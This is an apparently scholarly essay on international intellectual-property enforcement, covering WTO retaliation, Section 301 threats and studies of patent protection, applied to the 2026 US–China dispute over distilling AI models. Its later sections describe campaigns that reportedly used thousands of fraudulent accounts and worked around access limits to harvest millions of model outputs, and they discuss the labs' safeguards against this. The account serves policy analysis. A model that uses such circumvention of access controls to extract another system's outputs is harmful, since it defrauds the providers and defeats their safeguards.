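Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2013 got permission to suspend $21 million a year of American intellectual property rights. Suspending copyright would have avoided the harm that tariffs do to a small country's own consumers, but Froese reports that Antigua has not used the permission, for fear of antagonising the country on which it depends for trade. It asked for money instead, and the United States offered about $2 million. By 2022 the unused permission had built up to some $280 million.

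Brazil did better than Antigua. In 2009 it won the right to retaliate against American cotton subsidies by up to $147.4 million a year, partly by suspending intellectual property rights. The United States agreed to make annual payments and change its programmes before Brazil retaliated. Brazil's threat was more believable than Antigua's because it had a large market and companies able to copy protected goods. Froese counts the case as a success for retaliation, although at first the United States kept much of the subsidy by paying Brazil.

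A country could use this kind of retaliation against a leading AI exporter by suspending copyright in the exporter's software. It could not threaten to permit distillation, because TRIPS provides no right against distillation for it to suspend.

### The ruling on Chinese enforcement

All of these disputes needed a ruling that the other country had broken a rule, which is hard to get when the complaint is about weak enforcement. In 2007 the United States brought the first WTO case against China over counterfeiting and piracy (DS362). TRIPS requires criminal penalties for wilful copyright piracy "on a commercial scale". Chinese prosecutors could act only above certain thresholds, such as 500 illegal copies. Washington argued that this gave smaller commercial pirates a safe harbour.

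The panel rejected that argument in its report of January 2009. It held that what counts as commercial scale depends on the product and the market, and that the United States had not produced enough evidence about Chinese markets to show that the thresholds were too high. Much of the American evidence came from newspaper articles and industry reports.

The panel ruled more clearly for the United States on another point, finding that Chinese law broke TRIPS by denying copyright to works the censors had banned. China amended the law in 2010, without any retaliation. The amendment changed one article of a statute and did not require China to close any disc factories.

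An AI treaty that required "adequate" testing of dangerous models or "effective" action against stolen weights would run into the same difficulty, because the complaining country would have to prove what was happening inside another country's companies.

### Retaliation without a working appeals court

Even a clear breach is now harder to punish. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, has lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments. The WTO cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can appeal and keep the winner from ever receiving permission to retaliate. Froese notes that two Canadian complaints about American duties on lumber are stuck in this way.

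According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), 132 members asked in November 2026, for the 102nd time, to begin filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. The United States refused again, saying that the body had invented obligations that members never accepted, and cited 56 examples. At the same meeting, Brazil requested a panel on new American duties under Section 301, and the United States objected. If Brazil asks again, members can stop the panel only by consensus, but an American appeal could block any ruling Brazil won.

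Some WTO members, including the EU and China, have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators, but the United States has not joined them. An AI agreement enforced through WTO rulings could therefore work between the EU and China but not against the United States.

Governments have meanwhile gone back to retaliating on their own judgment. When the United States taxed foreign steel and aluminium in 2018, Canada, Mexico and the EU retaliated without waiting for a WTO ruling, and later exchanged their tariffs for quotas of duty-free sales. South Korea, which negotiated first and did not retaliate, accepted a fixed limit of 70% of its earlier sales. Froese takes this as evidence that retaliation worked, but Japan did not retaliate either and still got a flexible quota in 2022, which weakens his case. China, Turkey and Russia all retaliated and got no relief from the metal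 tariffs. China had aimed its tariffs at Republican districts, and Froese cites an estimate that foreign retaliation lost the party about five seats in the 2018 elections to Congress, but Washington kept its tariffs on China.

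## Economic studies: what copying did for the copiers, and when they stopped

Counts of trade threats show which governments gave way, but not what they would have done without the threats. South Korea might have protected foreign books in the 1990s without pressure, once its own publishers had more to sell. Economists have tried to find out by measuring what countries gained from copying, and by comparing what changed in many countries before they strengthened their laws.

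### What free reprinting was worth to Americans

In *Does Copyright Piracy Pay?*, Khan (2004) used American publishing between 1790 and 1920 to test whether countries protect foreign work once they have work of their own worth protecting. She collected copyright registrations, lawsuits, 2,658 book prices, about 1,500 profit margins and information on 1,367 literary authors.

Khan's price data do not support the American writers' complaint that reprints undercut their books. The data cover books published by the Boston firm Ticknor and Fields between 1832 and 1858. MacGarvie and Moser (2015), in *Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship*, note that the firm's pirated European books sold for more than its copyrighted American ones. Khan also found that the lack of legal copyright did not reduce publishers' profits.

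Publishers usually reprinted foreign books that had already sold well in their home countries, so the higher prices may reflect the authors' fame. The data also stop about 20 years before firms like Munro's published the cheap editions that gave American authors the best reason to complain.

The price comparison cannot show what British novels would have cost if Americans had protected them, but a change in British law gives a better idea. An 1814 act, which Parliament passed mainly to make publishers deposit books with libraries, also extended copyright from 28 years to the rest of the author's life if that was longer. For authors who had died soon after publication, it doubled the term from 14 years to 28. In earlier work with Xing Li, MacGarvie and Moser found that prices rose sharply in response to the longer terms.

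Authors earned more too. In MacGarvie and Moser's data on 207 works of fiction by 105 writers, the median payment from publishers, adjusted for inflation, rose from about £84 before the act to £166 after it. Without Walter Scott, whose first novel came out in 1814, the median rose from £83 to £132. Demand for novels may have been growing anyway, so the act probably accounts for only part of the rise. Even so, the British evidence suggests that American copyright would have made British novels more expensive for Americans and sent more money to London.

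Khan found no evidence that the lack of international copyright had discouraged Americans from writing for a living, although the effect of the reforms varied with the kind of writing. Foreigners made up two-thirds of bestselling fiction authors between 1790 and 1829. Americans did markedly better relative to foreigners after the 1830s, and by the early twentieth century they were the majority of bestselling authors. Khan leaves open whether the 1891 act contributed to the later gains, but the act cannot have caused an improvement that began half a century earlier.

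Khan concludes that the United States gained from piracy and that its copyright policy followed its economic development. The evidence for a gain is good, though it covers only American interests. The evidence that policy followed development is weaker, because it comes from one country that changed its law once. American writers were doing much better by the 1840s, yet Congress did not change the law until 1891, after publishers had switched from opposing the change to supporting it. Having something to protect may be necessary for a change of policy, but in this case it did not determine the timing.

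### A score for every country's patent law

Studies of many countries don't rely on a single case, but they need a way to compare laws. Most use an index of patent protection from *Determinants of patent rights* (Ginarte and Park, 1997), which covered 110 countries every five years from 1960 to 1990. *International patent protection* (Park, 2008) extended the index to 122 countries and to 2005.

The index adds up five scores, each between 0 and 1. They cover which inventions a country will patent, which treaties it has signed, how long patents last, how owners can enforce them, and how far the government can restrict them. A country gets an eighth of a point for allowing patents on drugs, for instance, and a fifth of a point for signing TRIPS.

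| Country | Average, 1960–1990 | 1995 | 2000 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.14 | 4.88 | 4.88 | 4.88 |
| South Korea | 2.55 | 3.89 | 4.13 | 4.33 |
| Taiwan | 1.26 | 3.17 | 3.29 | 3.74 |
| China | 1.33 | 2.12 | 3.09 | 4.08 |
| Brazil | 1.22 | 1.48 | 3.59 | 3.59 |
| India | 1.03 | 1.23 | 2.27 | 3.76 |
| All countries | 1.80 | 2.58 | 3.05 | 3.34 |

Several of the largest increases came when countries had to meet terms set by outsiders. Brazil's score more than doubled between 1995 and 2000, when it passed the patent law that TRIPS required. India's rose by 1.49 points between 2000 and 2005, the year by which it had to allow drug patents.

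The index is a reasonable measure of formal adoption but a poor one of enforcement, because it scores what laws provide and not how well courts apply them. By 2005, for example, China scored higher than New Zealand, which had 4.01. The index also leaves out copyright and counts signing a treaty as protection in itself. In every income group, treaty membership contributed more to the rise in scores between 1990 and 2005 than any of the index's other four components did.

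### Domestic research or foreign markets

Ginarte and Park found that richer countries protected patents more strongly, but that income itself was not the reason. Stronger protection was associated with research spending, free markets and openness to trade, all of which tend to rise with income. Research spending made a difference only after a country's research sector had reached a critical size, and made none in the poorer countries. Their study comes closest to measuring Khan's thesis. If the same holds for AI, a government would begin to favour rules against distillation only when its own developers had enough models that others wanted to copy.

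*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation in Developing Countries* (Chen and Puttitanun, 2002) suggested that protection might first get weaker as a country develops, then stronger. In its model, a government sets one level of protection for the whole economy. Weak protection lets local firms imitate foreign products, which lowers prices, but it also lets them imitate local inventors, who then invent less. As a poor country's engineers become more skilled, they at first get better mainly at imitating, so the government gains by relaxing the law. Later they become good enough at inventing that the government gains more by tightening it. India fits the first stage. In 1970 it decided to stop granting patents on drugs themselves, and its generic drug industry grew.

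Chen and Puttitanun tested this on 64 developing countries between 1975 and 1995, using Ginarte and Park's index. Protection was lowest at an income of about $2,010 per person in 1995 dollars and rose on either side. That figure is approximate, since rounding in the published coefficients alone could put it anywhere from about $1,800 to $2,300.

The curve is also shallow. The estimated coefficients imply that a country with an income of $500 a head would score about 7% higher than one at the turning point, and a country with $10,000 about 9% higher. At the sample's average score, either difference is roughly 0.2 points, which a country can gain by signing one treaty. An income effect this small could not have produced changes as large as Brazil's or India's.

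Neither study measured foreign pressure directly. Auriol, Biancini and Paillacar (2022), in *Intellectual Property Rights Protection and Trade*, tried to separate it from a country's own development. They assumed that a government respects foreign patents when it would otherwise lose exports worth more than its home market gains from copying. The importer in the tariff model faces the same choice, with the lost exports here serving as the penalty.

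To measure the exports at stake, they added up the sizes of the economies of all the other countries that protect patents strongly, giving more weight to those nearby or with a shared border, language or colonial past. A government cannot increase this total by exporting more or by changing its own patent law, so the measure is better than actual exports for working out cause and effect.

Across 112 countries between 1985 and 2005, patent protection was stronger where foreign markets with strong patent laws were larger. The markets of countries with weak patent laws had no detectable effect. The result held when the economists allowed for separate trends on each continent. Among developing countries, protection rose with the size of the markets with strong patent laws. It levelled off or fell only among a few small, rich and very open economies, such as Switzerland and the Netherlands.

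The U-shaped relation with income per head disappeared when they compared each country with itself over time, but they found a U-shape with the total size of the economy. Small, poor countries protected patents to export, large developing ones copied for their own consumers, and large rich ones protected their own inventions. This pattern is less secure, because it lost statistical significance once they allowed for the continental trends.

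These results agree with the counts of Section 301 cases, in which countries that depended heavily on the American market gave way more often. But a large foreign market is an opportunity as well as a source of threats, and poorer European countries raised their standards early because they hoped for better access to the EU. Joining the GATT or the WTO added about 0.4 points to a country's score, but for countries that joined after 1995, up to half of that may come from the points the index gives for signing TRIPS.

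### What stronger protection did afterwards

A law that a country adopts under threat is more likely to last if it helps local inventors, but the evidence on whether such laws help them is contradictory.

*Do Stronger Intellectual Property Rights Increase International Technology Transfer?* (Branstetter, Fisman and Foley, 2006) examines American multinationals with subsidiaries in 16 countries that strengthened their patent laws in the 1980s and 1990s. After the reforms, the subsidiaries paid their parent companies more for technology and spent more on research. The increases were concentrated in companies that had relied heavily on patents before the reforms, whose subsidiaries increased their payments by more than 30%.

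Higher payments might mean only that parent companies charged more for the same technology, but the extra research spending suggests that some of the transfer was real. This transfer took place inside the multinationals, so a Taiwanese company that had been copying an American product would not have received any of it.

The findings on local inventors point in opposite directions:

| Study | Countries and period | Effect of stronger protection on patent applications by local inventors |
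|---|---|---|
| Chen and Puttitanun | Developing countries, 1975–1995 | A score 10% higher raises them by about 60% |
| Auriol and colleagues | 54 developing countries, 1985–2005 | A score one point higher cuts them by about 69% |

Both figures follow from the studies' coefficients, and both are too large to take literally. China recorded a rise of about one point between 1995 and 2000, and its inventors were soon filing far more patents than before. Auriol and colleagues also found that applications by foreigners rose by about 42%, though this was barely significant, while the total did not change, so on their estimates foreign inventions replaced local ones.

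The studies disagree partly because patent laws and inventors influence each other. To isolate the effect of the law, a researcher needs something that changes the law without affecting inventors in any other way. Auriol and colleagues used two such variables, both from 15 years earlier: the number of tractors in other countries, with nearer countries counting for more, and the number of students from neighbouring countries who were studying in democracies. The number of tractors may indicate how quickly a region adopts new technology, but a region that mechanises its farms may also produce more inventors for reasons unrelated to patent law.

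Chen and Puttitanun used income squared, trade and WTO membership to predict patent law. Trade and WTO membership had almost no predictive value, so the estimate depends on the doubtful assumption that income squared affects invention only through patent law.

The two sides also disagree about imitation. Auriol and colleagues counted cases in which a country began exporting a product that others had already invented. A one-point rise in the index cut these by about a third, though this result too was barely significant. By contrast, Branstetter, Fisman and Foley, working with Kamal Saggi, reported in 2011 that countries that reformed began exporting more new products and that their industrial output grew. Growth in the multinationals' subsidiaries could explain this even if local imitators shrank.

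Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between countries. Auriol and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Yi Qian, who found that drug patents encouraged domestic invention only in countries with higher incomes, better education and more economic freedom. Hudson and Minea, in *Innovation, Intellectual Property Rights, and Economic Development*, found that the effect depends on a country's income and how strong its protection already is. They concluded that a single worldwide standard is generally not the best choice, as Grossman and Lai had argued from theory.

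If protection helps local inventors only where there are already many of them, the timing of a threat matters. Germany threatened Switzerland when the Basel dye makers could already use the law Germany wanted. The same demand on a country without such companies may produce a law that nobody there has reason to defend.

### Causes that rose together

South Korea shows why it is hard to separate the effects of threats from domestic causes statistically. In the 1980s its income, research spending and sales to the United States grew quickly, and Washington threatened it with tariffs. Any of these could explain its new patent law. Park lists Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Mexico among the countries whose scores rose most, and points to their growing markets and research. But Korea, Taiwan and Chile had faced American pressure, and Mexico had joined a trade agreement with the United States that required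 stronger patents.

Researchers can control for fixed differences between countries, such as geography or legal tradition, and for shocks that affect all countries in the same year. Neither control helps much when several causes grow together within one country. Controlling for common shocks may even hide some of the pressure, because TRIPS applied to nearly every country at once.

Threats were not random either, because American companies complained most about countries whose factories copied well enough to take sales from them. Those factories were often close to inventing products of their own, so a country that gave in to a threat and later became an innovator may have been on that path already.

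Branstetter and his colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of a reform, because they compared companies within the same countries. A general boom should have raised payments by all subsidiaries, including those whose parents made little use of patents. Auriol and colleagues came closest to separating foreign markets from domestic development as reasons for adopting a law, but they did not include American threats. A better test would combine a record of those threats with each country's research spending and trade. In 2008 Park was still asking how important access to foreign markets was compared with a country's own growth and research.

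TRIPS required similar laws from countries at very different stages of development, so researchers can study enforcement separately from the laws themselves. *Factors contributing to the strength of national patent protection and enforcement*, by Papageorgiadis, Wang and Magkonis, compared 43 WTO members between 1998 and 2011 and found stronger enforcement where the patent system was used more. This matches the delay before Korea and Taiwan enforced their new laws. Stronger enforcement could also increase use, since companies have more reason to apply for patents in a country whose courts will enforce them.

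## The current dispute over copying AI models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that appeared to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1, at a reported training cost of about $6 million. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. American AI companies took their complaints to Washington, as drug, film and software companies had done in the 1980s. The earlier companies wanted other countries to adopt rights that already existed in American law, but no American statute gave anyone a right against distillation.

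### The record from February to December 2026

In February 2026, three American developers said that others were distilling their models on a large scale. OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had worked around its access limits to collect answers. According to Lawfare, Google described an attack that sent 100,000 questions to its Gemini models. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The table combines Anthropic's figures, as Sokhansanj gives them, with the description of each campaign in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

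| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading another model's answers |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Reasoning and use of tools by AI agents |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding and use of tools by AI agents |

These counts come from the company making the complaint, and they are weak evidence of how much the copiers gained. If an average exchange produced 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), 16 million exchanges would yield 16 billion. DeepSeek used about a thousand times as many, 14.8 trillion, in the main stage of training its V3 model. But developers use a stronger model's answers mostly in the later stages, where a small amount of good material can have a large effect. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers turned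 about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 examples for further training of a large Alibaba model.

The US government responded in April. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and the next day the White House accused entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) adds that the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message on 24 April. The bill would require the government to publish a list of companies that had extracted American models. The president could then choose whether to freeze their assets, which leaves room to bargain.

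The Trump administration was also trying to preserve its trade truce with China. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a panel of officials had approved adding those companies to the Entity List, which bars Americans from supplying listed companies with controlled goods without a licence. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Analysts in *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, welcomed the delay as a sign of steadier relations.

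At talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some of this collecting could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitment.

The argument became public later that month, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. On 21 July Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, threatened sanctions on Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft". The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July that it would take "all necessary measures" against American action, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). It also protested that day against a new 12.5% tariff under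 Section 301.

On 8 September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

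The agencies did not publish the evidence behind the charge, and some of their dates cannot be right. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The mistake does not disprove the accusation, but it is a reason to want to see the underlying records. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

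The advisory recommended defences for American companies and imposed no penalty. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had still not put a Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation. That month, CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) reported a milder bill that would have the US standards agency work on the problem. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the House bill. No sanction over distillation had been reported by early December.

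The US threats against China in 2026 had no deadline and did not specify what Chinese law should contain, whereas Germany's 1904 threat to Switzerland named a law, a deadline and a duty on dyes. The US administration had also shown that it would delay a penalty to protect the truce, so China had little reason to offer anything.

American companies may have achieved more by defending themselves. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had missed its November date for a new flagship model. One of its unnamed sources attributed part of the delay to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.AI still released a smaller model on 23 November. New American limits on overseas computing power took effect on 19 November, so later delays will be harder to attribute to the safeguards.

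### What the law protects

Copyright probably does not protect model weights in the United States, because copyright there requires a human author. A person writes the training program, but a computer calculates the weights. Trade secret law fits much better. Monash Lens counts weights, training data and training methods among the things that clearly qualify as trade secrets if the owner keeps them secret. TRIPS covers trade secrets, so China and the United States have both promised to protect foreign companies from the theft of weights.

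Prosecutors have used trade secret law against AI espionage, but not in a case over model weights. The US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A jury convicted him in January 2026.

A Chinese court has extended protection for AI models beyond trade secrets. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, offered a filter that turned a user's face into a cartoon, and its owner sued when a rival app, B612, released a similar one. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court found the structure and parameters (in effect, the weights) of the two models so alike that it held B612's operator liable. It ruled that using them was unfair competition because Douyin had invested in building the model and gained a commercial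 advantage from it.

An American company might be able to use this ruling, because the modern version of the Paris Convention, the patent treaty of 1883, requires members to protect one another's nationals against unfair competition. But the ruling involved a rival whose model had nearly the same weights as Douyin's. A distilled model has its own weights, so the ruling gives little help against distillation.

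American courts have also tended to allow companies to learn from a finished product. In *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, judges let companies take software apart to find out how it worked. Monash Lens compares distillation to this kind of reverse engineering, since the distiller observes what a model does without seeing inside it. Congress likewise let competitors study chip layouts when it banned copying them in 1984. A patent on a training method could in principle give more protection, but the developer would have to publish the method to get one.

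The best trade secret argument against distillation comes from *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court let a claim go ahead against a rival that had collected huge numbers of insurance quotes from a public website. Any visitor could see one quote, but the rival had allegedly taken enough to rebuild much of a private database. Sokhansanj thinks the case does not extend to distillation, because it also involved copied code and because a model's answers are not entries from a secret database.

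That leaves contract law, and the terms of service of both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so a company that trains on answers somebody else collected and published may owe the lab nothing. A lab also has to prove who broke the terms and what the breach cost it, which is difficult when the customer is abroad and used a false name.

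Using a false name to get access to an AI model may be more serious legally than training on its answers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that the main computer crime statute covers access to forbidden parts of a system, not misuse of permitted access. Breaking a website's terms is therefore usually not a crime. Sokhansanj argues that a company could still be liable if it uses false identities to return after a lab has cut it off. Lee likewise finds in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal result depends on how the developer got access. A developer that opened an account under its real name and trained on the answers would have broken a private agreement, but probably no intellectual property law.

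### Sanctions, restraint or legal distillation

Just Security's March article proposed raising the pressure on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in stages. The Commerce Department would first put the three companies on the Entity List. The president would then declare a national emergency over the extraction of American models, bar American cloud companies from supplying the three with computing power for training, and sanction the individuals responsible. If the companies continued, the government would freeze their assets. It would ease the pressure if they made verifiable commitments to stop. The main danger is Chinese retaliation, which would probably target critical minerals because American AI companies sell little in China.

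Unlike Washington's threats so far, the plan makes a specific demand and promises a reward. But the Entity List's record is discouraging. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025 for its alleged role in modernising the Chinese military, and the three agencies say that by mid-2026 it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. Its listing did not depend on distillation, so the case does not test the conditional threat that Just Security has in mind. It does show that a listed company can still get answers from American models. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a think tank memo, recommends that American policy address the connection between distillation and access to advanced chips.

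In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Ryan Fedasiuk (2026) argues that sanctions should be limited to fraud. He argues that nobody could enforce a ban on distillation, since any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that a ban would protect two or three leading labs at the expense of every other developer. Critics of the House bill have raised a related objection, that it relies on breaches of terms of service, which companies write themselves and can change at will, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). The critics would require proof of deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list.

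This narrower rule has an advantage in bargaining. The Chinese officials at Chengdu defended distillation but were open to acting against theft, and most countries already punish fraud. Pelc's study of Section 301 also suggests that governments give way more readily to demands they regard as legitimate. The weakness is enforcement, since Chinese police would have to investigate Chinese companies for defrauding American ones. In the 1990s, Beijing promised raids on disc factories but had trouble getting local officials to carry them out.

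Sokhansanj's article for the Institute for Law & AI argues for restraint until someone measures how much distillation matters. He points out that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet made some of China's strongest models. He would let labs share information about fraudulent accounts without risking antitrust liability, help them sue, and have the government's AI testing centre study whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) favours acting sooner. It argues that existing law is too weak to stop state-linked extraction, but also recommends changing the bill to protect legitimate research.

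The technology writer Ben Thompson has argued for making distillation legal. Contract is now the main legal obstacle, so such a law would mostly have to stop labs from enforcing their bans on distillation. American developers could then distill openly, as Chinese developers now do secretly, and Chinese companies would have less need for false accounts. The labs that pay to train the strongest models would bear the cost. Their response is hard to predict, but they might spend less on new models or offer their best ones only to selected customers.

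China's commerce ministry says that distillation is a neutral technique and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The ministry is right that the practice is common. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University built a model called Alpaca by training a Meta model on 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model. Elon Musk acknowledged in court in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. But the ministry's argument does not address the complaint about fraudulent accounts, and the licences of open-weight Chinese models usually allow American companies to distil them.

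Much of this disagreement is about how much Chinese companies depend on the outputs of American models. According to AsiaOne, an American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason China had narrowed the gap, while two people who knew the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several. Fedasiuk expects that ending distillation would slow China's progress but not halt it. The labs' safeguards could help settle the question if they keep improving. If distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' work, as the agencies believe, their models should then fall steadily further behind.

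### The charge that American labs copied first

American labs trained their models on huge amounts of text and images, much of it without asking the authors. After Anthropic's disclosure in February, Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". The charge is awkward for the US government, which wants other countries to see distillation as theft.

Just Security argues that Chinese companies' copying of American models differs from American labs' copying of books, because the Chinese companies used false accounts and American authors can sue American labs. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a case brought by authors, a federal judge held that training on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library from pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book.

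That remedy was less open to foreigners than to Americans. The settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office within set time limits, and many foreign authors never register there. The Berne Convention abolished such formalities as a condition of copyright, but American law still requires prompt registration to claim the largest damages. A Chinese novelist whose book was in the pirated library could therefore easily have received nothing.

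Courts also disagree about whether weights can contain copies of the works a model learned from. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had stored song lyrics and so infringed copyright. A week earlier the High Court in London had held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used to train it. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, a treaty protecting weights would also have to protect the authors whose work the weights contain. China could reasonably ask for that protection in return for protecting American models.

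### Do Chinese labs want protection?

Khan's explanation predicts that China will favour protection once its companies own models that others want to copy. Chinese models are already in demand. Chen and Li cite data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, showing that Chinese models had more weekly use on the service than American ones for 19 consecutive weeks up to early September. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, but nearly 200 American startups also asked Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

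Many Chinese developers, however, give their weights away. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows anyone to distil it. A novelist who sells books abroad loses money when a foreign printer copies them, but a company that publishes its weights wants people to copy them, because wide use brings it reputation, outside improvements and some paying customers for its hosted service. It gains nothing from a rule against distillation, and may lose access to the answers from other models that it trains on. Chinese AI exports can therefore grow for years without Chinese developers demanding protection as American authors and Basel dye makers did.

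Some Chinese companies show signs of the opposite interest. Alibaba published many of its Qwen models but did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest in 2025. ByteDance, which owns Douyin, sells access to its main Doubao models without publishing them, and its lawsuit over the cartoon filter is a step Khan would expect an owner to take. MiniMax and Z.AI both sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now have investors who will want profits. But Baidu, which had long defended closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family in June 2025.

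Companies that publish their models' weights still care about credit. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires very large commercial users to display the model's name. In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived one of its Pangu models from Alibaba's Qwen, which Huawei denied. Alibaba's licence allowed anyone to build on that Qwen model, so the dispute was about honesty and credit rather than payment. A right to be credited might attract more support in China than a right to forbid distillation.

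Chinese researchers have another reason to limit distillation. The Shanghai Jiao Tong team warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. The government has not taken this view. AsiaOne reports that eight Chinese agencies encouraged distillation in a January 2026 manufacturing plan because it makes AI cheaper to run in factories. The commerce ministry cites American distillation of Chinese models to defend the practice and does not ask Washington to stop it. If Chinese companies asked their own government for protection against distillation, that would be better evidence of a change than the number of users they have abroad.

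The American side is divided too. American startups gain from cheap Chinese models that may be partly copied from American ones, much as American readers once gained from cheap copies of British books. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than domestic ones. These companies can lobby their own government against carrying out its threats.

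### Government controls on weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a short-lived rule that would have required a government licence to export the weights of some closed models to most countries, with exemptions for companies from close allies. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a level that few if any models had then reached. The rule did not cover published weights, and it exempted any closed model less powerful than the best published one. A strong open release by a Chinese company could therefore have freed a similar American model from control.

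The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-class partners. Its AI plan that July encouraged American developers to publish weights. But Chen and Li mention a press report that Washington still used export controls in 2026 to temporarily curb foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

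Since August 2020, China has also required licenses to export some AI technologies, including the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses. The United States was then pressing TikTok's owner to sell the app. Beijing could extend the requirement to the weights of China's strongest models, but that would reverse its support for open models and take cheap models away from the American companies that have lobbied against sanctions.

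The House bill, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), protects only closed-source models owned by Americans, so it offers China nothing in exchange for similar protection. In 1984, by contrast, Congress opened American protection for chip designs to any country that moved towards a similar law. If the AI bill did the same, a foreign developer of closed models could report an American company for copying them, provided the developer's government gave Americans the same right. This would affect American companies little at first, as there have been few complaints that they copied closed Chinese models. It would also give Alibaba and ByteDance something to gain from a Chinese law.

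### What an agreement on weights could exchange

The closest precedent is a September 2015 agreement between presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that neither government would carry out or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. American officials had signaled weeks earlier that they were preparing sanctions, which probably helped produce the agreement. The security company FireEye later counted far fewer break-ins by Chinese groups, but it dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The agreement did not last. In 2018 a senior official of the National Security Agency said that China was well outside its limits.

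An agreement on AI models would have to cover more than hacking by governments. The table sets out one possible bargain.

| Subject | What the United States would gain | What China would gain | What either side could withdraw after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of closed weights | Chinese prosecutions, and a ban on using stolen models | The same protection for closed Chinese models | Its own prosecutions, but not the stolen copy |
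| Fraudulent accounts | Chinese action against the companies behind them | Legal access to some American models | Access to the next model |
| Publishing dangerous weights | Notice and testing before release | A promise not to ban tested Chinese models | The promise, but not the published weights |

Rules against stealing closed weights would be the easiest to write but hard to enforce, because a thief can run a stolen model in private. Neither government is likely to promise to stop spying for military purposes, which the 2015 agreement did not cover either.

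Specific reciprocity is better suited to the problem of fraudulent accounts. An American lab can give a Chinese company an account, watch how it is used and close it if the company misuses it, and the two sides can repeat the exchange with every new model. Today OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so Chinese companies have no legal access to lose. Offering legal access would give the labs something to withdraw, although American officials who fear military use of the models' answers would object.

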